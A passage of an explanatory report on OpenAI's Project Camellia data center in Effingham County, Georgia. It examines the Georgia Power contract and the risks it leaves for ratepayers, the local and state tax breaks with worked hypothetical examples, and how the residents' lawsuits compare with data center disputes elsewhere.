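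The Public Service Commission's staff approved the contract, and the five elected members didn't have to vote, though WSB-TV's *New data center may use more electricity than anything else in Georgia* reported that the commission approved it. Under the commission's April 2025 *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations*, staff have 30 days to object to a contract with any new customer of 100 megawatts or more. The contract counts as approved if they don't object, and even if they do, it goes through unless the elected members act within another 30 days.

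Tom Bond, the regulator's director of utilities, said in mid-August that staff would object to the contract unless Georgia Power agreed to changes (Kann, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*). It would have been their first objection under the new rules. Georgia Power extended the deadline to 26 August, and about an hour before it expired, staff and the company filed a joint statement with new protections for customers. Alicia Johnson, who represents Effingham's district on the regulator, had demanded close scrutiny of the contract and supported the result.

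### How the rules protect households

A utility builds power plants and recovers the cost, plus a profit, from its customers over decades. If it builds for a data center that closes or uses less power than expected, its other customers could have to pay for the plants.

Georgia's main defense is a minimum bill. Each month, a large customer pays the standard rate for the power it uses or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. If it leaves early, it owes the minimum for every month left in the contract. The minimum is supposed to cover the plants and power lines the utility needs to serve that customer. But when regulators approved this system, their staff had seen only a framework for setting the minimum, not a calculation they could reproduce.

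The state rule directs Georgia Power to use its discretion in a way "designed to protect existing customers from bearing any of the costs". That is weaker than OpenAI's claim that under state rules its costs "cannot be passed on to existing ratepayers", because the utility could follow the rule in good faith and still set a minimum bill that was too low.

The August agreement adds a second protection for customers below 100 megawatts. In the joint statement filed with the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026), Georgia Power agreed not to ask them to cover the resulting shortfall if a data center ends its contract early. Suppose a data center's exit leaves $500 million of forecast costs uncovered. If it pays $350 million in termination charges and Georgia Power resells the spare capacity for $100 million, the shortfall is $50 million, which the utility can't ask households to cover.

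The utility calculates any shortfall across all its data center customers, so extra revenue from the others would help cover it. Households would avoid a surcharge but could lose savings that the extra revenue might have brought them.

| What could go wrong | Who is meant to pay | What could still reach households |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI uses less power than it ordered | OpenAI, through the minimum bill | The difference, if the minimum is too low |
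| OpenAI leaves early | OpenAI, then Georgia Power or other large customers | Costs above the original forecast, or after the contract would have ended |
| New plants cost more than forecast | OpenAI, if regulators raise the standard rates it pays | A share of the increase, because the minimum bill stays fixed |
| The contract ends before the plants are paid off | Whoever uses the plants next | The remaining cost, if no large customer replaces OpenAI |
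| Other expected data centers never sign | Georgia Power, from 2029 to 2031 | Costs after 2031 |

Gas plants can outlast the contracts used to justify building them. A new gas unit at Plant McIntosh is due to open in November 2030 and is expected to last 45 years. A 25-year contract that began in 2028 would end in 2053, with 22 years of the plant's life left. The plant would still be useful if Georgia needed the electricity, but if demand were too low, other customers might have to pay for it.

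The environmental group NRDC (2026) joined the Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy in asking for a contract of at least 20 years. OpenAI's contract would be long enough if the 25 years apply to its minimum bills. But Georgia Power mentions the 25 years in its announcement only when describing the power cuts, and the Georgia Public Service Commission's *PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers* (2025) describes contracts of up to 15 years.

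### If the demand falls short

In December 2025, before OpenAI's deal was public, regulators approved 9,885 megawatts of new power supply, mostly for data centers. OpenAI's contract equals about a third of that.

The regulator's staff had advised against approving so much. That November, in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, Newsome, Hayet and Wellborn (2025) recommended approving 3,125 megawatts, approving another 4,298 only if enough customers signed contracts, and rejecting the rest, including the new unit at Plant McIntosh. They estimated that the full expansion would cost customers $3.4 billion a year by 2031, or about $20 a month for a typical household if everyone shared the cost equally. The estimate left out the new transmission lines that data centers would need.

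The $20 figure measures the risk and is not a forecast of anyone's bill. It assumes the cost is spread over all the electricity Georgia Power expected to sell in 2031, presumably including sales to data centers. If the utility built everything and the data centers never came, the cost per household could be higher.

Georgia Power won approval for the whole expansion by agreeing to cover the risk itself from 2029 to 2031, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025). The regulator said this would leave time to cancel projects if data centers didn't sign. OpenAI's contract has since made it less likely that the new plants will lack customers, but has also made Georgia Power heavily dependent on one company.

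The protections therefore rely on OpenAI's ability to pay, perhaps for decades. NRDC cites Meta's project in Louisiana, where regulators approved three gas plants partly because of a guarantee to protect other customers. The same day, Meta sold 80 percent of its ownership in the data center through a deal that could let it leave in as little as four years. NRDC wants large customers to put up cash or bank letters of credit, which are safer than a parent company's promise. Georgia Power hasn't disclosed what OpenAI put up, and OpenAI said in July that it was still working on the project's financing.

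Households could pay more even if OpenAI stays and pays every bill. Regulators usually divide the cost of power plants by how much electricity each group of customers uses during the busiest hour of each month. NRDC warns that this method could assign roughly half the cost of new plants to households, even when utilities build them for a data center. The August agreement doesn't change the method. Regulators will have to address it when they next set rates, in a case that Georgia Power must file by July 2028.

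### Cutting power at peak times

OpenAI's promise to give up as much as 1,000 megawatts at peak times is one of the better parts of the deal for other customers. That is more than the 757 megawatts the new McIntosh unit would produce, and Georgia Power says it will need to build less as a result. The utility can reduce the supply itself, without relying on OpenAI to cooperate. The public doesn't know how often or for how long it can do this.

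The campus could still draw 2,200 megawatts when it cuts its power use. If regulators measure OpenAI's share during one of those hours, they may assign it a smaller part of the cost of power plants that it uses the rest of the year.

### Whether household bills will fall

Georgia Power says that revenue from data centers will save a typical household $180 a year from 2029 to 2031. That figure comes from its promise of $15 a month in "downward pressure" on rates for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, up from the $8.50 it promised in December 2025.

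Kann and Swartz (2026) explain in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* that downward pressure means rates will be $15 lower than they otherwise would have been. If other costs add $25 to a monthly bill, the bill will still rise by $10. The Current GA (2026) adds in *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* that storm damage and fuel costs could outweigh the savings.

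The promise is partly binding. When Georgia Power asks for new rates in 2028, it must assume at least a set amount of extra revenue from large customers, about $950 million a year according to WSB-TV. If the revenue falls short, the utility can't use a lower estimate to justify higher rates for those years. However, the increase from $8.50 to $15 depends on regulators approving enough contracts to use the whole 9,885-megawatt expansion, and OpenAI's contract alone isn't enough.

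Liz Coyle, who runs the consumer group Georgia Watch, told Kann and Swartz that the agreement was "full of 'ifs'". Georgia Conservation Voters, an environmental group, said the agreement might be the most advanced data center regulation in the country, but only if a majority of the elected regulators enforce it in 2028.

The promised savings will be hard for outsiders to check. GPB (2025) reported that in December regulators rejected a motion from critics who wanted public accountability for the savings. Two of the regulators said the time to examine the revenue projections was 2028. The August agreement at least requires Georgia Power to publish a summary of each new contract and to report twice a year on its data center customers.

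### What the tax agreement promises

The memorandum gives OpenAI its 15-year, 50 percent discount in return for $4 billion and 80 jobs in each of five phases. The company will make an annual payment instead of paying ordinary property tax, and the county, the schools, the hospital system and the development authority will share it.

The payment is probably half the normal property tax, as the Effingham Herald describes it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution instead describes it as half of the property's *appraised* value multiplied by the tax rate. Taken literally, that would be more than the full tax, because Georgia taxes only 40 percent of a property's value.

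The agreement also fixes OpenAI's tax rate at the 2026 level, even if local governments later lower or raise their rates. If rates rise, homeowners and other businesses will have to cover the increase.

The development authority says local governments will receive more money with the discount than without it. This could be true for the schools. Georgia gives extra money to school districts with little taxable property per pupil, and the agreement keeps OpenAI's campus out of that calculation, as The Current GA reported. The schools gain if this preserves more state money than the discount costs them. The county government doesn't receive that state money, so it gains only if OpenAI would have gone elsewhere without a discount.

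Brandt Herndon forecasts payments of $870 million over the 15 years, but the contract sets a formula rather than a total. That would average $58 million a year, about eight times what Georgia Power, the county's largest taxpayer, paid in 2025. The discount is equally large, or roughly $2.2 million for each of the 400 promised jobs.

### A worked example for one phase

A mill is $1 of tax for every $1,000 of taxable value. One $4 billion phase is taxed on 40 percent of its value, or $1.6 billion, so each mill raises $1.6 million a year, or $800,000 with the discount.

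At a hypothetical rate of 20 mills, the full tax would be $32 million in the first year, and OpenAI would pay $16 million. But computer equipment loses value quickly. In the table, $1 billion of the phase is buildings that keep their value, and $3 billion is equipment that loses a fifth of its original value each year. This split and the depreciation rate are also hypothetical.

| Year | Market value | Full tax | Tax with the discount |
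|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.0 billion | $32.0 million | $16.0 million |
| 2 | $3.4 billion | $27.2 million | $13.6 million |
| 3 | $2.8 billion | $22.4 million | $11.2 million |
| 4 | $2.2 billion | $17.6 million | $8.8 million |
| 5 | $1.6 billion | $12.8 million | $6.4 million |
| Total | | $112.0 million | $56.0 million |

Without depreciation, OpenAI would pay $80 million over the five years, so depreciation costs local governments $24 million in addition to the discount. Payments would rise again if OpenAI replaced its old chips. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says the company designed the campus for regular upgrades, but the reported investment targets cover only the initial construction.

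The example also gives a rough check on Herndon's forecast. At 20 mills, a finished $20 billion campus that never lost value would pay $80 million a year with the discount, or $1.2 billion over 15 years. The forecast is about a quarter lower, which leaves some room for the campus to be built gradually and to depreciate.

OpenAI's tax bill will depend heavily on the appraisals. The memorandum lets OpenAI hire its own appraiser, subject to the county's approval. In this example, every $1 billion taken off the appraised value would save the company $4 million a year.

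### Sales tax on equipment and electricity

A state tax break could be worth more to OpenAI than the local discount. Georgia has exempted equipment for large data centers from sales tax since 2018, and lawmakers have extended the exemption through 2031. They voted in 2024 to pause it for new projects, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill. OpenAI's July announcement doesn't mention the exemption, though the project should be large enough to qualify.

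Georgia's sales tax rate is 4 percent, so the exemption would save OpenAI $120 million in state tax on the $3 billion of equipment in the example. That is about twice what the property tax discount would save it over five years. The exemption would also save OpenAI $30 million for each percentage point of local sales tax. Equipment for the last phases, due by 2034, would not qualify unless lawmakers extended the exemption again.

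Sales tax on OpenAI's electricity could bring in money that the $870 million forecast doesn't include, but the county hasn't published an estimate of it. If the campus used 22.4 million megawatt-hours a year at a hypothetical price of $60 each, its annual power bill would be about $1.3 billion. Each percentage point of local sales tax would then raise about $13 million a year, if no exemption applied.

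### Could homeowners stop paying county tax?

County manager Tim Callanan says the project could let the county end its property tax on homesteads "as early as next year", under a plan called "Project Zero". Homesteads are owner-occupied homes, so landlords and businesses would still pay the tax, and renters would benefit only indirectly, if at all.

OpenAI's tax payments can't explain that timetable, because Callanan was talking about 2027 and the first construction phase doesn't start until 2028. The county would need another source of money, most likely the development authority's $346.5 million from the land sale. That one-time sum could pay for several years of tax relief, but OpenAI's annual payments would eventually have to replace it.

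Homeowners would still owe school tax, which county officials hope will fall to the state minimum of 10 mills. At that rate, the owner of a $350,000 house would owe $1,400 a year before any exemptions. If the county's own rate were a hypothetical 7 mills, ending its homestead tax would save the same owner $980 a year.

The memorandum doesn't require the county or the school board to cut anyone's taxes. They set their rates every year, and future members could decide to spend OpenAI's money on roads, teachers or other services for a growing population. When the 15 years end, OpenAI will start paying ordinary property tax at whatever rates apply then. Its property will also count as local wealth again, which could reduce the schools' state funding.

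## Whether a ruling for the residents would stop the project

Even a win in court would be more likely to delay Project Camellia or improve its terms than to end it. The three lawsuits have not stopped crews from preparing the site. The November suit could cost OpenAI money but wouldn't take away its permission to build. The zoning suit threatens the campus only if data centers were illegal on the site before August. The environmental group One Hundred Miles could cause the most disruption by persuading a judge to void the land sale, but the development authority might then approve the sale again in public.

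### What the county has decided while the suits are pending

The county commissioners have negotiated the design of the campus with OpenAI but have not reconsidered whether to allow it. They were due to vote on the site plan on 3 November, but commissioner Roger Burdette wanted clearer assurances about noise and safety, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). The Statesboro Herald reported that Burdette proposed a delay after a long exchange with the representative of Octans GA LLC, OpenAI's affiliate. He wanted to be sure, among other things, that the company would build a promised 20-foot earth berm. The commissioners approved the plan two weeks later, once OpenAI had extended the berm.

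Opponents of the project backed a write-in candidate in the 3 November midterms who got almost 1,000 votes but did not win a seat. If a judge strikes down the zoning, the commission that decides what to do next will probably be as supportive of the project as the one that approved the site plan.

Commissioners were already considering a moratorium on future data centers in early August, according to the Effingham Herald. The paper's article *Effingham County Faces Calls for Stricter Data Center Rules* (2026) reports that residents pressed for one again in October, along with a rule making data centers a conditional use. Commissioners put off the moratorium until January because they wanted to hear from the county's cities and their own attorneys needed time to refine the wording.

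The conditional-use proposal was due for a vote on 3 December. In the meantime, a developer who files a complete application could claim the right to a decision under the current rules.

Other governments in the region have moved faster. Van Brimmer reports that OpenAI's announcement led several coastal counties and cities to pass moratoriums. Neighboring Bulloch County acted before the announcement. Its commissioners extended their 90-day moratorium to the end of 2026 and told staff to draft an outright ban, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Bulloch Commissioners Voice Opposition to Data Centers, Vote to Extend Moratorium* (2026). McIntosh County, farther down the coast, now requires data centers to get special use permits after public hearings (Vimalanathan, *McIntosh County mandates special use permits for potential data centers*, 2026). Effingham's conditional-use proposal is closest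 to McIntosh's approach.

### What OpenAI still needs

OpenAI needs the county to approve its development plan before construction starts in early 2027. It also needs the federal wetlands permit. A refusal or a long review of that permit could hold up work on the wetter parts of the site, whatever happens in the lawsuits.

To give OpenAI the tax discount, the development authority must still take back legal title to the land. Georgia authorities usually arrange such discounts by issuing bonds to the company, taking title to the property and leasing it back. A superior court judge must approve the bonds at a hearing that local residents can join. If the Effingham authority uses bonds for OpenAI, opponents will have another chance to challenge the discount. Nobody can contest the bonds' validity once a judge has approved them and the time for an appeal has passed.

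Opponents of another Georgia project won at this stage in 2022, when a judge refused to approve the bonds behind a large tax break for Rivian, an electric vehicle maker that planned a factory east of Atlanta. The Georgia Court of Appeals reversed that decision the next year.

### If the residents win damages

Of the three suits, the November suit poses the least threat to the campus itself. In the earlier hypothetical, an owner whose house lost $28,000 in value could receive $84,000. If 500 households won that much, the total would be $42 million, or about 0.2 percent of OpenAI's planned $20 billion investment, which is too little to make the company abandon the site.

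Georgia's racketeering act also lets superior courts do more than award damages. After protecting the rights of innocent people, a judge can revoke a permit that a state agency granted or order a wrongdoer to give up real estate. To get such an order, the three residents would need a case in Superior Court instead of State Court, and they would still have to prove the crimes.

The suit could affect the project indirectly, through a settlement. OpenAI might prefer one to months of testimony about how it negotiated, especially while it is asking other communities to accept its data centers. The two sides could agree to measures that a jury cannot order, such as permanent noise monitors or an offer to buy the closest homes.

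### If a judge voids the zoning ordinance

A ruling against Ordinance 2026-352 would bring back the county's earlier table of permitted uses. If that table validly listed data centers, OpenAI could continue the project. If it didn't, the county would have no lawful basis for issuing building permits for a data center, and the site plan approval could also become invalid. Commissioners could then pass the same rule again with the proper notice and hearing.

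The county could pass the ordinance again quickly. If a judge voided it on 1 March 2027, the county could publish a notice in the Effingham Herald on 10 March, hold a hearing on 6 April and take the final vote on 20 April, seven weeks after the ruling. A planning board hearing, if the county's code requires one, could fit into the same period. Commissioners could hear every objection and still pass the ordinance unchanged.

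Unlike in last August's vote, though, residents would know which project the ordinance was for, and OpenAI would need something from the commission. Commissioners could make data centers a conditional use, then review Camellia in public and set conditions on night noise, backup generators and construction traffic. This is probably the most valuable realistic outcome of the zoning suit for the neighbors, because many of OpenAI's promises about those matters are now hard for anyone to enforce.

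### Whether OpenAI has vested rights

The doctrine of vested rights protects landowners from some rule changes that a government makes partway through a project. In *Barker v. County of Forsyth* (1981), the Georgia Supreme Court explained that an owner can acquire a right to a building permit by spending substantial sums in reliance on the existing zoning and on officials' assurances. The owner keeps that right even if the county changes the zoning before issuing the permit.

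In *WMM Properties v. Cobb County* (1986), the same court listed what an owner may rely on:

- permits the government has already issued
- the law in force when the owner filed a complete application
- development plans that officials have approved, formally or informally
- officials' assurances that a permit will probably follow

OpenAI has a strong claim to protection from new rules because it has bought the land and the commission has approved its site plan. The county's zoning verification letter would strengthen that claim if it covered a data center. The money OpenAI has spent on engineering and site work may support the claim better than the price of the land, because an owner can resell land. If the commission adopts a moratorium or makes data centers a conditional use, Camellia should be able to continue under the old rules.

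The vested rights doctrine gives OpenAI much less help against the zoning suit. It protects an owner when a valid law changes, but a ruling that voids the ordinance would mean it was never valid. The Georgia Supreme Court held in *Corey Outdoor Advertising v. Board of Zoning Adjustments* (1985) that a permit issued in violation of a zoning ordinance gives its holder no vested right. Under state law, officials also cannot bind the public when they exceed their powers, so county manager Tim Callanan's assurances about the zoning could not make up for a missing hearing.

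If the ordinance first made data centers lawful on the site, OpenAI could not have relied on it when Octans bought the land in July, before the final vote. Since 2 September, OpenAI has been spending money despite a public lawsuit challenging the zoning, which makes its reliance harder to defend as reasonable.

#### How construction could settle the question

Building quickly may protect OpenAI more than the doctrine does. If construction is finished and the challengers never obtained an order to stop it, Georgia courts often treat the dispute as moot, meaning that a ruling would have no practical effect. Even if the case isn't moot, few judges would order a company to demolish a working data center because a county failed to publish a notice.

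The residents could still ask for a temporary order to stop construction, but the judge might require them to post security to cover OpenAI's losses if they later lost the case. At an assumed interest rate of 5 percent, the $773.6 million tied up in the land costs OpenAI about $3.2 million a month. Three homeowners would probably be unable to guarantee that amount for long. A judge can set a lower amount or none, but the size of the possible loss would also count against granting the order.

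### If a judge voids the land deal

One Hundred Miles wants the court to void key parts of the development authority's deal with OpenAI. The tax discount and the land sale raise different problems.

The authority could probably restore the tax discount if a judge voided the 21 July vote because of poor notice or a vague agenda. The board could properly announce another meeting and approve the memorandum again. Until then, OpenAI would lose the discount, and the public would lose OpenAI's commitments in the memorandum on jobs, investment and peak power use.

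Undoing the land sale would be much harder. Normally the buyer returns the land and the seller refunds the price, but the authority received less than half of what Octans paid. It could not refund the full amount without recovering money from the park's private developer.

The authority has also begun to commit money from the project. On 31 August its board approved sending $21 million to the county and $9 million to the school district to help lower property tax rates for 2026, the Effingham Herald reported. As much as $90 million could be available over three years, for uses including roads, water and sewer work. Each payment would make a refund harder, and homeowners who had received a tax cut would have a reason to oppose a refund.

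All this gives the authority a strong incentive to save the sale. If the missing step was a public vote on disclosed terms, the board could hold one now, since the price is already public. One Hundred Miles could argue that a later vote cannot revive a void deed, but the authority could then sign a new deed on the same terms. OpenAI would have to agree, and it has few reasons to refuse because its power contract for the site would take a long time to replace elsewhere.

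A second vote could still improve the deal for the public. For example, the authority could insist on putting the $80 million in community benefits into the contract. But its board would have to want better terms than it accepted in July, and a court can't make it want them.

### How similar disputes ended

| Dispute | What the challengers alleged | Outcome | Did building go on? |
|---|---|---|---|
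| Project Sail, Coweta County, Georgia | The county broke zoning procedures and wrongly rezoned rural land | Residents were still pursuing legal action in July 2026 | Not settled |
| Digital Gateway, Prince William County, Virginia | The county failed to advertise a hearing properly | Two courts voided the rezonings | No, a ban on disturbing the land stayed in force |
| Saline Township, Michigan | The township unlawfully excluded a data center | The township settled with the developer | Yes |
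| Rivian factory, Georgia | The factory did not comply with local zoning | Residents lost | Yes |

#### Digital Gateway

The Virginia case is the most encouraging for the Effingham residents. Developers wanted to build dozens of data centers near Manassas National Battlefield Park, according to States Newsroom's *Va. Court of Appeals stops major data center development* (2026). Potomac Local's *Digital Gateway Projects Halted* reports that the county board approved three rezonings by 4 votes to 3 in December 2023. Homeowners sued the next month because the county had not given proper notice of the hearing.

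Judge Kimberly Irving agreed with them in August 2025, voided the rezonings and ordered the county to redo the vote, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The Virginia Court of Appeals upheld her decision in March 2026. Boleman (2026) explains in *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio* that the court held the rezonings void from the start because the county had broken the state's advertising rules. The length of the hearing made no difference. The law firm Williams Mullen warns in *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026) that counties can also lose large projects by failing to make the documents available to the public in time.

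Prince William County could have advertised the hearing correctly and voted again. Instead, its board decided in April not to appeal, after the county had spent at least $1.6 million defending the rezonings, according to Development Docket (2026), which summarizes land-use news. The developers took the case to the Virginia Supreme Court without the county's support. The American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group that had also challenged the rezonings, urged the court to reject their appeal.

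The legal victory in Virginia lasted partly because of politics. The board that approved the project was about to leave office, and a new chair who opposed it took over in January 2024. Opponents in Effingham have not won a comparable political change. The Virginia land was also rural before the vote, so voiding the rezonings took away the developers' right to build data centers there, but the OpenAI site will remain industrial whatever happens to the ordinance.

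The timing would favor OpenAI more than it favored the Virginia developers. Irving ruled about 19 months after the homeowners sued, and the appeal took about 8 more months. At that pace, the Effingham zoning suit would get a trial ruling in April 2028 and an appeal ruling near the end of that year, when OpenAI's first phase may already be open, since the company plans to open it in 2028. The Virginia challengers had a ban on disturbing the land in the meantime, but the Effingham residents have no similar protection.

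#### Project Sail

Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, did much of what Effingham's critics wanted. It imposed a moratorium from May to December 2025 and wrote a data center ordinance before it considered Project Sail, a 900-megawatt campus, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Coweta County approves massive 'Project Sail' data center*. Commissioners then debated the project in public and approved the rezoning 3 to 2 in April 2026.

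They did so even though the promised tax revenue had shrunk. The developer, Atlas, first forecast more than $1 billion a year for local governments, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus* (2026) reports that this was a mistake and that the latest estimate was about $100 million. Project Sail suggests that an open process in Effingham might not have kept OpenAI out.

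Coweta residents sued on 5 May. The Citizen's *Coweta Residents Sue to Block Project Sail Data Center* (2026) reports that they accuse commissioners of violating zoning procedures, ignoring environmental concerns and improperly opening about 829 acres of rural conservation land to heavy industry. According to WSB-TV, they want the court to void the rezoning and permanently block the data center. That is more than the Effingham residents requested in their zoning suit. The Coweta residents named the county and Atlas as defendants, so their suit may fall outside Georgia's limited waiver of government immunity.

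BTW Media's *Coweta County halts new data centre proposals* reports that Coweta has since imposed another moratorium on new proposals. Effingham may also end up with strict rules for later projects and one very large campus that those rules do not cover.

#### Saline Township

Saline Township, Michigan, a farming community near Ann Arbor, refused in September 2025 to rezone land for a data center campus intended for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, Related Digital, sued within days and accused the township of exclusionary zoning. Michigan law forbids local governments from completely excluding a land use for which there is a demonstrated need.

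The township settled in October through a court-approved agreement that let the campus go ahead with limits on noise and water use. The developer promised about $14 million for purposes such as fire services and farmland preservation. Construction followed even though the township had voted against the project, but the township gained written, enforceable conditions. Effingham lacks such conditions for most of OpenAI's community promises.

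Effingham could face similar pressure if a judge voided the ordinance and commissioners then refused to pass it again. Georgia has no equivalent of the Michigan law, but its courts can strike down zoning that seriously harms an owner and does little for the public. OpenAI would point to the price it paid and to the warehouses already in the park. The county could reply that a 3.2-gigawatt campus affects its neighbors far more than a warehouse does, and it would have a fair chance of winning. But the county would have to pay for a long case against a company with much more money.

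#### Rivian

The Rivian dispute suggests another defense for OpenAI. Residents of Morgan County argued that Rivian's factory had to follow local zoning, while the state said that land it owned was exempt. The residents lost, and Rivian broke ground in September 2025. OpenAI could try a similar argument once the development authority takes back legal title to the Effingham site. Its case would be weaker because the authority is a local body, not the state, and because OpenAI would keep control of the land.

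After the Morgan County residents lost, the state and a local development agency tried to make six property owners pay more than $337,000 in legal fees. Judge Stephen Bradley refused and found that the owners' two lawsuits were far from frivolous, according to AP News' *Georgia judge won't award attorneys fees to governments* (2025). That ruling does not bind a judge in Effingham, but it should reassure residents who worry about having to pay the government's legal fees if they lose.
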